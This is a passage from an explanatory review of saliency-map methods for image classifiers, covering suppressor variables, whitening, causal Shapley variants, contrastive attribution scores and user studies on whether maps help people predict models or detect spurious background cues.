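- **Moving:** a T or an L at a random position and rotation.
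- **XOR:** both shapes in every image, each either brightening or darkening the background. The label depends on whether they do the same thing.

Each task had three versions of 40,000 images each, with backgrounds of independent noise, blurred noise or greyscale ImageNet photographs. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels just outside a shape, which are the suppressors, contain information about the noise underneath it.

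The accuracy figures suggest that the models used them. On the linear task, a linear classifier was 89.7% accurate with independent noise and 100% accurate with blurred noise, even though the shapes were fainter against the blurred noise.

Clark and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and counted any attribution outside the shapes as an error. In most cases the maps were worse with blurred noise than with independent noise. No method was best overall. In the moving and XOR tasks with blurred noise, a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all the saliency methods.

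Suppressors may not account for the whole difference. The researchers adjusted the visibility of the shapes separately for each background so that the models were at least 80% accurate. In the moving task, where the attribution share on the shapes fell most clearly, the shape's weight in the image was 0.575 with independent noise but only 0.375 with blurred noise. Fainter shapes could also have made the maps worse. The edge detector's success is unsurprising, since the shapes have much sharper edges than the blurred noise around them.

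The XOR task also reveals a gap in the statistical association property. Each shape is equally likely to be bright or dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the label. If the property were applied literally, a correct map could not highlight either shape, even though the two together determine the label. Clark and colleagues avoid this by also counting features related to the label by construction. For real photographs, the definition would have to include combinations of features, or it would rule out correct maps of some joint dependencies.

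### Can whitening remove the problem?

Suppressors work because features are correlated, so removing the correlations might help. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) applied four kinds of whitening and a related technique, partial regression, to the 8×8 version of XAI-TRIS, with 10,000 images per dataset. They trained new models on the transformed images and tested the same 16 saliency methods.

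Three kinds of whitening brought the average scores for blurred noise almost up to those for independent noise. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, helped least. The improvement also varied between saliency methods and models.

The techniques ranked differently in theory. In the two-feature example, only partial regression, which replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from the others, led the best classifier to give the suppressor a weight of zero. With the noise values used above, $X_1$ becomes $X_1 - 1.01X_2$, the same combination that the original classifier computed, so the new classifier still uses the suppressor through the first feature.

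The image results call for the same caution because each "pixel" is a mixture of original pixels after whitening, so a map that highlights only the shape can still describe a prediction that depends on the background. The map also explains a newly trained model instead of the original one, a weakness that whitening shares with ROAR. Whitening may therefore be useful to someone building a new model, but it can't show whether an existing one relies on context. Clark and colleagues conclude that it offers no fundamental protection against suppressors.

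### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe propose a different remedy, cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley". Their main example is a blood test for diabetes in patients who ate breakfast when they should have fasted. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise. Breakfast doesn't affect who has diabetes, but it changes what the reading means. With the noise and the 15% rate of diabetes that Martin and Haufe assume, a reading of 130 after 20 grams of carbohydrate implies a 99% probability of diabetes. After 100 grams, the probability is below 0.1%. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast a negative attribution, as if it protected against diabetes.

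cc-Shapley changes how the other features enter the calculation. Ordinary Shapley values ask what a feature adds once we have observed the values of the others. cc-Shapley asks what it adds if we set those values by intervention, written $\text{do}(T)$ for a set of features $T$:

$$I_{\text{do}(T)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, \text{do}(T)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(T)]$$

cc-Shapley then averages these differences over all sets $T$ with the usual Shapley weights. If someone forces the glucose reading to be 130, the reading no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast can't explain it away. Breakfast therefore gets an attribution of zero, and the glucose reading gets the credit for the benefit of knowing about breakfast. Unlike a rule that examines one feature at a time, cc-Shapley can still credit two features that predict the label only in combination.

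Calculating it requires knowing which variables cause which and assuming that no hidden variable affects several of them. Working out the causes usually takes expert knowledge, though algorithms can sometimes do it from data, as one did in Martin and Haufe's tests on 3,000 simulated systems with eight features. The method also needs two fitted models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features, so in this form it is practical only for small problems.

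Martin and Haufe did not apply the formula to images. A causal diagram needs variables with a fixed meaning, such as breakfast, whereas a pixel may show wall in one photograph and tomato in the next. Someone would first have to turn the image into variables such as lamp colour and ripeness. Even then, the formula describes how features relate to the label, not how a particular classifier works. It could show that the wall is no sign of ripeness, but not whether a given classifier corrects for it.

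### The case for showing suppressors

Most saliency methods are meant to show what influences the output. By that standard, a map that leaves out the wall is wrong, because changing the wall's pixels changes the prediction.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced Integrated Gradients, makes a similar idea a formal requirement. As Haufe and colleagues summarise it, if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. In Example B, the output is 1 for the input (0.7, 0.3) and 0.7 for the baseline (0.7, 0). Only $X_2$ differs between them, so $X_2$ must get a non-zero attribution. The statistical association property requires $X_2$ to get none, so no method can satisfy both requirements.

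A map that leaves out suppressors can also hide a weakness in the model. If a grower installs the tomato classifier in a shed with pink walls, the classifier will make mistakes that never appeared in the original data. An engineer might have tested for this after seeing the wall highlighted, but would have had no reason to if the map showed only tomatoes.

Methods that avoid suppressors can mislead someone comparing two models. Suppose one tomato classifier corrects for the lamp and another uses only the tomato's redness. In Example A, the linear activation pattern assigns zero to $X_2$ for the best classifier, even though that classifier uses $X_2$. For a classifier that outputs only $X_1$, the covariance between $X_2$ and the output is about 0.51, because the output still contains the uncorrected noise. The method therefore highlights the wall for the classifier that ignores it and leaves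 it blank for the one that uses it. This is useful for checking whether lighting disturbs the predictions, but it misidentifies the pixels the classifier uses.

Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different explanations. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs, for example, needs to know every feature that the model uses. But they argue that the statistical association property is necessary for diagnosing models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to change in the world. Haufe co-authored all the studies of suppressors described above, so most of the evidence for their view comes from one research group.

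The argument is convincing for discovery and for intervention, but less so for diagnosis:

| Question | What a map needs to show | Include suppressors? |
|---|---|---|
| Would altering these pixels change the prediction? | Influence on the output | Yes |
| Which features might be signs of a disease? | Association with the disease, alone or in combination | No |
| What should a doctor change to treat it? | Causal effect on the disease | No |
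| Does a hiring model favour one sex? | Influence on the output and the role of the feature | Yes, with their role explained |

The hiring model shows why a single number per feature isn't enough. Haufe and colleagues point out that a model may give weight to an applicant's sex because it uses sex as evidence of ability, or because it uses sex to remove a difference between the sexes from another feature. A regulator would want to know about the weight in both cases, but might object to only one.

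For a photograph, an experimenter could start with a map of influence and check whether each highlighted part of the context is associated with the label. A part with no such association may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with something else. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter could vary the suspected source of noise, such as the lamp, and see whether the wall keeps the prediction steady. A uniformly black background could not pass this test because it carries no information about the noise.

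### Why husky, rather than what?

The context a map should highlight also depends on which class the prediction is compared with. Suppose a classifier labels an image "husky". The animal's face adds 4 to the husky score and 1 to the wolf score, while the snow adds 2 to the husky score and 3 to the wolf score. A map for "Why husky?" should highlight both, giving the face 4 and the snow 2. A map for "Why husky rather than wolf?" should give the face 3 and the snow −1, because the snow favours wolf. If the snow adds nothing to the beagle score, it is evidence for husky in a map for "Why husky rather than beagle?"

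A map of the probability already contains such a comparison. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, the gradient of the log probability of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}$$

A pixel's effect on the log probability of husky is its effect on the husky score minus its average effect on all the class scores, weighted by each class's probability. If wolf is the only serious rival, snow can raise the husky score and still lower the probability of husky by raising the wolf score more. Two maps of the same prediction can therefore disagree about the snow if one explains the score and the other the probability.

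The choice of alternative also affects the statistical association property. If huskies and wolves appear in snow equally often and beagles rarely do, snow is associated with the label when the choice is between husky and beagle, but not when it is between husky and wolf.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, organise such questions along two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not Shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a single class ("Why husky?") or a group of classes ("Why dog?"). They propose four scores, each based on blacking out the regions that a map ranks highest, from 10% to 90% of the image:

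| Score | Example question | What should happen as the regions go black |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why sports car and not convertible? | Convertible gains on sports car |
| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why sports car and not other cars? | Sports car becomes less probable and other cars more so |
| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why car? | Cars become less probable on average |
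| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why car and not truck? | Cars become less probable and trucks more so |

For a map that explains why the model favours class $B$ over class $A$, the first score is the area under the curve of

$$f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)$$

where $f$ is the probability and $x_\alpha$ is the image with the top fraction $\alpha$ of the map blacked out.

Elisha and colleagues adapted existing saliency methods to these questions and tested them on four networks. IIA, which three of the four researchers had helped develop, did best. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its CCS was 25.1, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for Integrated Gradients. The researchers also concluded that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because PGS and CGS were higher than CCS and CGC. But the four formulas measure different quantities, so a higher score on one doesn't show that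 its question is easier.

The scores have the usual weaknesses of removal tests. Black patches can distort predictions, although the researchers report similar trends with blur and noise. The tests also don't separate object from context. A contrastive map could score well by highlighting either the husky's face or a background that favours husky. Finding out which mattered would still require changing the face and the background separately.

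## How is a saliency map's usefulness to people measured?

Researchers measure a saliency map's usefulness by running experiments with people, because no score computed from the map alone can show how much it helps someone. A developer and a doctor, for example, may need different maps of the same prediction. The results of these experiments vary widely. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies, 47 of which compared saliency maps with no maps. Of those 47, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found that the maps made people worse at the task. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can find different effects in different conditions. Much of the variation comes from differences in the participants' tasks.

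### Four designs and the control groups they need

| What participants do | What it can show | What it can't show | Control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate their satisfaction with a map or their trust in the model | Whether people like the map and find it clear | Whether they understand the model | People who rate maps that ignore the model, such as edge maps |
| Predict the model's output on new images (simulatability) | Whether they have learned a rule that the model follows | Whether knowing the rule helps them in their own work | People who study the same images and outputs with no maps, or with uninformative ones |
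| Judge whether a prediction is right | Whether maps help people catch mistakes | Whether they know why the model made the mistake | People who see the image and the prediction but no map |
| Do a job together with the model | The practical gain | What caused the gain | The model alone, the person alone, and the two together without maps |

Uninformative maps are a useful control because any extra picture might make participants look at the images more carefully. In a simulatability test, researchers should also hide the maps while participants predict the model's answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) points out that a map could simply encode the model's answer, which would let people predict it perfectly without understanding anything. When participants judge whether the model's predictions are right, researchers should report results separately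 for right and wrong predictions, since someone who accepts every prediction will judge all the right ones correctly.

Some researchers instead test whether people can recognise what a map highlights. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues showed participants only the highest-ranked parts of a photograph and asked them to classify it. Grad-CAM's selections were easy to interpret for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects, while XRAI's showed the opposite pattern. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants had to work out the target of maps without knowing the text prompts behind them. Both designs favour maps that show a recognisable object. If a classifier uses snow to identify wolves, a faithful map of it would do badly, because people can't recognise a wolf from a patch of snow.

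### What ratings leave open

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used ratings to compare plain gradient maps from three kinds of network. The first was trained normally, and the second was trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations meant to cause mistakes. The third had the same adversarial training plus a layer that smooths the network's internal feature maps. Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision each rated 60 maps from 1 to 5 on whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification.

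The normal network's maps averaged 2.08 for information, the adversarially trained network's 2.99 and the smoothed network's 3.33. For trust, the averages were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, respectively. When the students compared the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand.

The students had no task, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they understood any of the networks. One student praised a map because it "better matches the object", which judges the map's plausibility. By that standard, a faithful map of a network that relied on the background would get a low rating.

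The students also put more trust in the networks that were less accurate on ordinary test images. The normal networks correctly classified about 90% of these images and the other two kinds about 80%, although those two were much better at withstanding adversarial changes. The maps' faithfulness scores on ROAD hardly differed, ranging from 0.20 to 0.24 for the two datasets that the students saw. Ratings can still help to predict whether people will be willing to use a map.

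### Learning to predict the model

Colin and colleagues measured understanding directly. Participants studied a set of images with the model's outputs and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's outputs for new images without maps. If $f(x)$ is the model's output, $\psi^{(K)}$ is a participant who has studied $K$ images with maps and $\psi^{(0)}$ is one who has studied the same images without maps, the utility score is

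$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\Pr\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{\Pr\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. The formula doesn't use the true label, so participants have to predict the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

The researchers recruited 1,150 people online, and 723 passed checks that they understood the task and were paying attention. Each task had eight groups of about 30 people, and each person took part in only one group. Six groups saw maps from different saliency methods, one saw no maps, and one saw maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the model. Everyone completed three sessions, each with five images to study and seven to predict. An overall utility score combined the results of the three sessions.

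There were three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** the classifier, an Inception network, relied on the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images shown, so a participant who simply named the animal would predict its output only 50% of the time.
- **Leaves:** the classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves can't be told apart by shape. Participants had to notice finer features, such as veins or the edge of the leaf.
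- **ImageNet:** a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. It was again wrong on half of the images, and participants had to work out when.

These are the overall utility scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over no maps.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
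| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last husky session, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the outputs, compared with 63% for those without maps. The gains on leaves were smaller, partly because people without maps already averaged 75%. No method helped on ImageNet, and the scores below 1 there don't show harm, because the differences between groups were not significant. The scores for the unrelated maps (0.95, 1.02 and 0.94) only weakly support Colin and colleagues' suggestion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

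### Why the background task was different

A saliency map shows which regions of an image a model relied on, but not which features of those regions mattered. In the husky task, knowing the region was almost enough to explain the classifier's predictions. Participants probably expected the classifier to rely on the animal, so a map that highlighted the ground corrected their main mistake, and they could easily tell snow from grass. With the foxes, a map might highlight the ears of both species without showing which features of the ears led the network to predict one species over the other.

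To test this explanation, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a score designed to match human judgements. Similarity was 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Across all three tasks, higher similarity went with lower utility, and the researchers suggest that maps stop helping above some level of similarity. But Integrated Gradients still helped people significantly on leaves, where its similarity was 0.41, as high as any method's on the foxes.

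The size of the evidence also affected which methods did well. Backgrounds are large, which suits the coarse maps of Grad-CAM and Occlusion. The plain gradient breaks a large region into scattered specks, and it tied for last among the six methods on huskies. It tied for first on leaves, where the network seemed to use fine details.

The husky result is encouraging for using saliency maps to study context, but it covers only the simplest case, in which the classifier relied on one large region in place of the object. If a classifier needs both a racket and a tennis court, people who see both highlighted can't tell what will happen when one is missing. The three tasks also differed in their images, their networks and how hard it was to guess the model's rule, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of context.

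### Do faithfulness scores predict utility?

Colin and colleagues compared each method's utility with its deletion score. The relation was weak and possibly negative. On huskies and leaves, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Insertion and a third faithfulness score, μFidelity, did not predict utility any better.

This suggests that a good deletion score is not evidence that a map will help anyone. Faithfulness may still matter, because the comparison included only six methods, and deletion scores depend on the filler and the model as well as on the map. A map can also be faithful but too complicated to read. For huskies, simpler maps, measured by how well they compressed as JPEG files, tended to be more useful, but the results for leaves were inconclusive.

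*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, performance and mathematical scores in one experiment. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from one of three methods. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three images with maps, estimated how often a ResNet-50 was right about that class, and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

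| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

The three kinds of measure gave different results. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants with Grad-CAM estimated accuracy best, but only by two or three percentage points. Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven mathematical scores. There was no group without maps, so the experiment can't show whether any of the methods helped.

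The researchers also tested whether participants estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better scores. They did for deletion scores with Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but for insertion scores with LIME, their estimates were worse for classes with better scores. For Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, estimates were also better for classes whose maps had a larger share of attribution inside the object's box. Participants may have assumed that a classifier is accurate when its maps stay on the object, which would mislead them about a classifier that uses context successfully. All these associations are based on 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so a few unusual classes could account for several of the associations.

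### Judging whether a prediction is right

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. Two of their four methods produce heat maps: Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are networks that match parts of an image to examples from the training set. They tested all four methods on photographs of similar bird species, and the two heat-map methods on ImageNet photographs as well. Participants didn't see the names of the predicted classes, so they couldn't rely on their own knowledge.

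In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was right. The table shows how often they said yes:

| Method | Birds, right predictions | Birds, wrong predictions | ImageNet, right predictions | ImageNet, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% | 71% | 55% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | – | – |
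| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | – | – |

Participants accepted most of the wrong predictions. Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. Participants could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones, but the study had no group without explanations, so it can't establish that the explanations caused the trust. Some participants may tend to say yes regardless, although a group without explanations would have had nothing to judge by because the class names were hidden.

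The second task reduces this problem by asking participants to choose which of four possible classes for an image is correct, with an explanation shown for each. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71% of the time when the model was right but only 26% when it was wrong. When asked instead which class the model had chosen, they were right 69% of the time when the model was right and 54% when it was wrong. People could therefore learn something from Grad-CAM maps about which class the model preferred, but not whether that class was correct. On ImageNet, accuracy with Grad-CAM was 51% for right predictions and 30% for wrong ones.

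Participants also rated their own understanding of the method, averaging 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after they learned how well they had done. They still said they would give up the explanations only for a model that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on how risky its use was.

Colin and colleagues object that HIVE simplified the more complicated explanations before showing them, which hides a disadvantage of those methods. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for hiding information that prototype networks use to decide, such as how strongly each part matched. These objections mainly affect the comparison between heat maps and prototypes, not the results for Grad-CAM.

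### People and models working together

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included the control group that HIVE lacked. Its 320 online participants saw an image with a ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence, and decided whether to accept the label. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best preserve the prediction), or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Another group saw a map from a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier.

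There were 161 participants for ImageNet and 159 for a harder set of 120 dog breeds. The average accuracy of their decisions, in percent, was:

| Extra information | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people's scores did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map, even though one was made without using the classifier. People shown the similar images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM maps. On dogs, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps or the similar images did significantly worse than people given no extra information. Two thirds of the predictions in the image pool were wrong, half of those errors because of adversarial changes, so someone who rejected every label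 would have scored about 67%. The scores therefore partly reflect how willing each group was to reject labels.

Nguyen and colleagues also left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs in practice. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the model's confidence is above a threshold. The rule made the right decision for 80.8% of ImageNet photographs. People who saw only the label and confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a map reached roughly 87 to 89%. Without the confidence-only group, the whole gain over the rule would have looked like an effect of the maps. On dog images, the rule reached 81.1%. People who saw similar images did better, at 82.9%, but all other groups did worse than the rule, with or without a map.

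Maps that covered the object more accurately did not help people much more. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between people's accuracy and the map's localisation score was 0.15 to 0.22, depending on which score was used. In the other comparisons, it was −0.12 to 0.07. HIVE also found almost no relation between localisation and people's confidence in a prediction.

In a small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers, the six who saw similar images were right 77% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68% of the time. That is too few people to say much about experts, but Müller's review reports that maps usually don't help medical experts classify scans either, and in one study the maps led experts to see disease in normal images. Maps were more consistently useful for teaching, where people who saw them while learning to tell similar classes apart did better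 on a later test.

### Does a useful map have to be faithful?

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Saliency Cards* that faithfulness is too broad a goal. A saliency map is an abstraction, so it must leave out most of what the model does. A complete description would be something like a printout of the model's weights, which nobody could use. Since every method keeps some information and leaves out the rest, they see no reason to expect one method to pass every test or suit every user.

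"Saliency Cards" proposes documenting each saliency method with ten attributes, which cover how the method works, how its map responds to changes in the model or the input, and how people perceive the result. Users can choose the attributes that matter for their task. A radiologist interviewed for the paper wanted a method that always gives the same map, because small differences could affect a diagnosis. A developer looking for spurious correlations was interested in maps that vary, since they might reveal several reasons for one prediction.

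Colin and colleagues agree that a useful explanation must simplify, but warn that it can mislead people if it is unfaithful. Müller, Thoß and colleagues also argue against favouring methods that make sense to people but misdescribe the network. For example, Boggust and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients with a black baseline to a model with random weights, and the map still seemed to show a meaningful pattern, as in the sanity checks. They warn that a similar map of a mammogram could lead to unnecessary treatment.

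A map may leave things out, but not something that would change the user's decision. A utility test can miss such an omission if its images are badly chosen. Suppose the classifier uses only snow, but its maps highlight the animal. Participants will wrongly conclude that the classifier recognises wolves. If every wolf in the test stands in snow and every husky on grass, they will still predict every output correctly. The test reveals their mistake only if it includes huskies in snow or wolves on grass. The husky task included such images, so half of the classifier's predictions were wrong.

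## Do saliency maps help people discover that a model relies on context?

In the husky and wolf task, saliency maps helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that relied on the background. A developer checking a new model that seems to work has a harder job, because they must decide whether it relies on something it shouldn't without knowing what that might be. Researchers study this by planting a cue in the training images, such as a background or a hospital's tag on an X-ray, then testing whether saliency maps reveal it and whether people act on what the maps show.

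### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, so the background alone was enough for its predictions, though it may have learned to recognise the animals too.

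The researchers used SSIM to compare maps from 15 saliency methods with two masks on 190 images. Both masks give the animal no importance. The strict mask gives all the importance to the background, while the relaxed mask weights the background by the method's own map of the same scene without an animal. Scores on the relaxed mask ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. On the strict mask, 13 of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while random noise scored close to zero.

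The other two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored 0.06 and 0.08 on the strict mask but 0.89 and 0.98 on the relaxed one. Both involve squaring, which exaggerates strong attributions and shrinks weak ones, so their maps were probably a few bright spots on a dark field. Such a map resembles another map of the same kind but not an evenly bright background.

A high score on the relaxed mask does not by itself show that a saliency map reflects the model's use of the background. An edge detector could also score well, because it would trace the bamboo stalks with or without a dog in front of them. A better test would compare these maps with maps of the same images from a network that had not learned to use the background.

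### Why didn't people reject the biased model?

For their study with people, Adebayo and colleagues trained a different network, a ResNet-50 that recognises ten dog breeds. They gave each breed its own background, so every beagle stood in a canyon and every Great Pyrenees in snow. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs, predicted labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether each model was ready to sell. These are the median ratings, with means in brackets:

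| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Relies on the background | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |

People clearly preferred the sound model when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but rated the biased model slightly higher when they saw Integrated Gradients maps. Even with SmoothGrad, they rejected the biased model less firmly than a model trained on random labels, which they rated 1.31 on average.

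For all three methods, most participants said that the biased model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the predicted labels probably looked right. The map was therefore the main sign that the model was faulty. The other faulty models made visible mistakes, and participants mostly gave those mistakes as their reason for rejecting them.

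A map that highlighted the canyon also didn't show testers what they most needed to know, which was how the network would label a beagle on a sofa. One photograph of a beagle outside the canyon, with its predicted label, would have been more informative.

The question itself may have made the ratings more lenient, because people can know a model is biased and still think it is good enough to sell. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew about its bias.

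The study had no group without maps, so we can't tell how much the maps lowered the ratings. The researchers scored maps against masks only for the bird and dog network, so the dog-breed maps may have been less accurate, particularly those from Integrated Gradients.

### Cues that nobody has mentioned

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) addressed the developer's problem more directly, giving the example of an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They used three datasets: hand X-rays sorted by the patient's stage of development, knee X-rays sorted by arthritis severity, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they linked one class to a planted signal, which was a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred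 background.

To check that a network had learned the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the linked class. If $f(x)$ is the predicted class, $x_s$ is the image with the signal added and $j$ is the linked class, the score is

$$\Pr\big(f(x_s) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

They called a network biased if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then used SSIM to make four comparisons:

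| Measure | What it compares | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The biased network's map of an image with the signal, and a mask of the signal | The method finds the signal |
| Cause for concern | The two networks' maps of an image without the signal | The map gives no warning of the bias |
| False alarm | The two networks' maps of an image with the signal | The map doesn't show which network is biased |
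| False alarm against the mask | The normal network's map of an image with the signal, and a mask of the signal | The method highlights a signal the network doesn't rely on |

The results for SmoothGrad were typical of the gradient methods:

| Measure | Tag: hands | Tag: knees | Tag: dogs | Blur: hands | Blur: knees | Blur: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
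| Cause for concern | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| False alarm | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| False alarm against the mask | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 | – | – | – |

When the image contained the tag, SmoothGrad highlighted it reasonably well for the biased network, but almost as well for the normal one. On dog images, the match with the tag was 0.76 for the biased network and 0.73 for the normal one, and on knee images the two scores were nearly equal. Someone who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not have concluded that the network relied on it. A normal network's output may still shift a little when a tag appears, so some of its highlighting of the tag could be faithful.

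Adding the signal made the two networks' maps more alike in every column. It should have made them less alike, because only one network relies on the signal. On hand X-rays, adding the tag raised similarity from 0.39 to 0.55. Scaling may explain part of the increase, since a very bright tag leaves the rest of both maps dark, and matching dark areas raise SSIM.

A good score for finding a known signal can mislead, as Guided Backpropagation's results show. It matched the tag best of the four methods tested, scoring 0.76 to 0.88. But it also scored 0.61 to 0.81 for normal networks, and on images without the tag, its maps for the two networks were more alike than any other method's. It seems to highlight tags whether or not the network relies on them. This is consistent with its poor results when researchers randomise a network's weights.

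Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that maps give no warning when the signal is absent. The evidence is mixed. By their own rule of thumb, an SSIM between 0.2 and 0.4 is only weak similarity, so the gradient methods' maps did differ between the networks. But this difference might not help an engineer, who usually has one network and no normal copy to compare it with. Two normal networks trained from different random starts might also produce maps that differ this much.

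### Telling people what to look for

The same researchers asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, again from 1 to 5. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one kind of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, or the training images with most influence on the prediction. These are the median ratings:

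| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Biased model, not told | Normal model, told | Biased model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No group rejected the biased model without a warning, but SmoothGrad maps did have some effect. Among people who knew nothing about the signals, the biased model's median rating was 3 with the maps instead of 4, a statistically significant difference, while the normal model's stayed at 4. The maps made people hesitate, similar to the result of the 2020 study.

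The warning didn't lower the SmoothGrad rating further. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores gave the biased model a 2. TCAV reports a separate score for each concept, so someone who suspects that the model relies on a tag can check the score for "tag". But someone must first think of that concept and collect example images of it, so TCAV helps people confirm a suspected cue rather than discover an unknown one.

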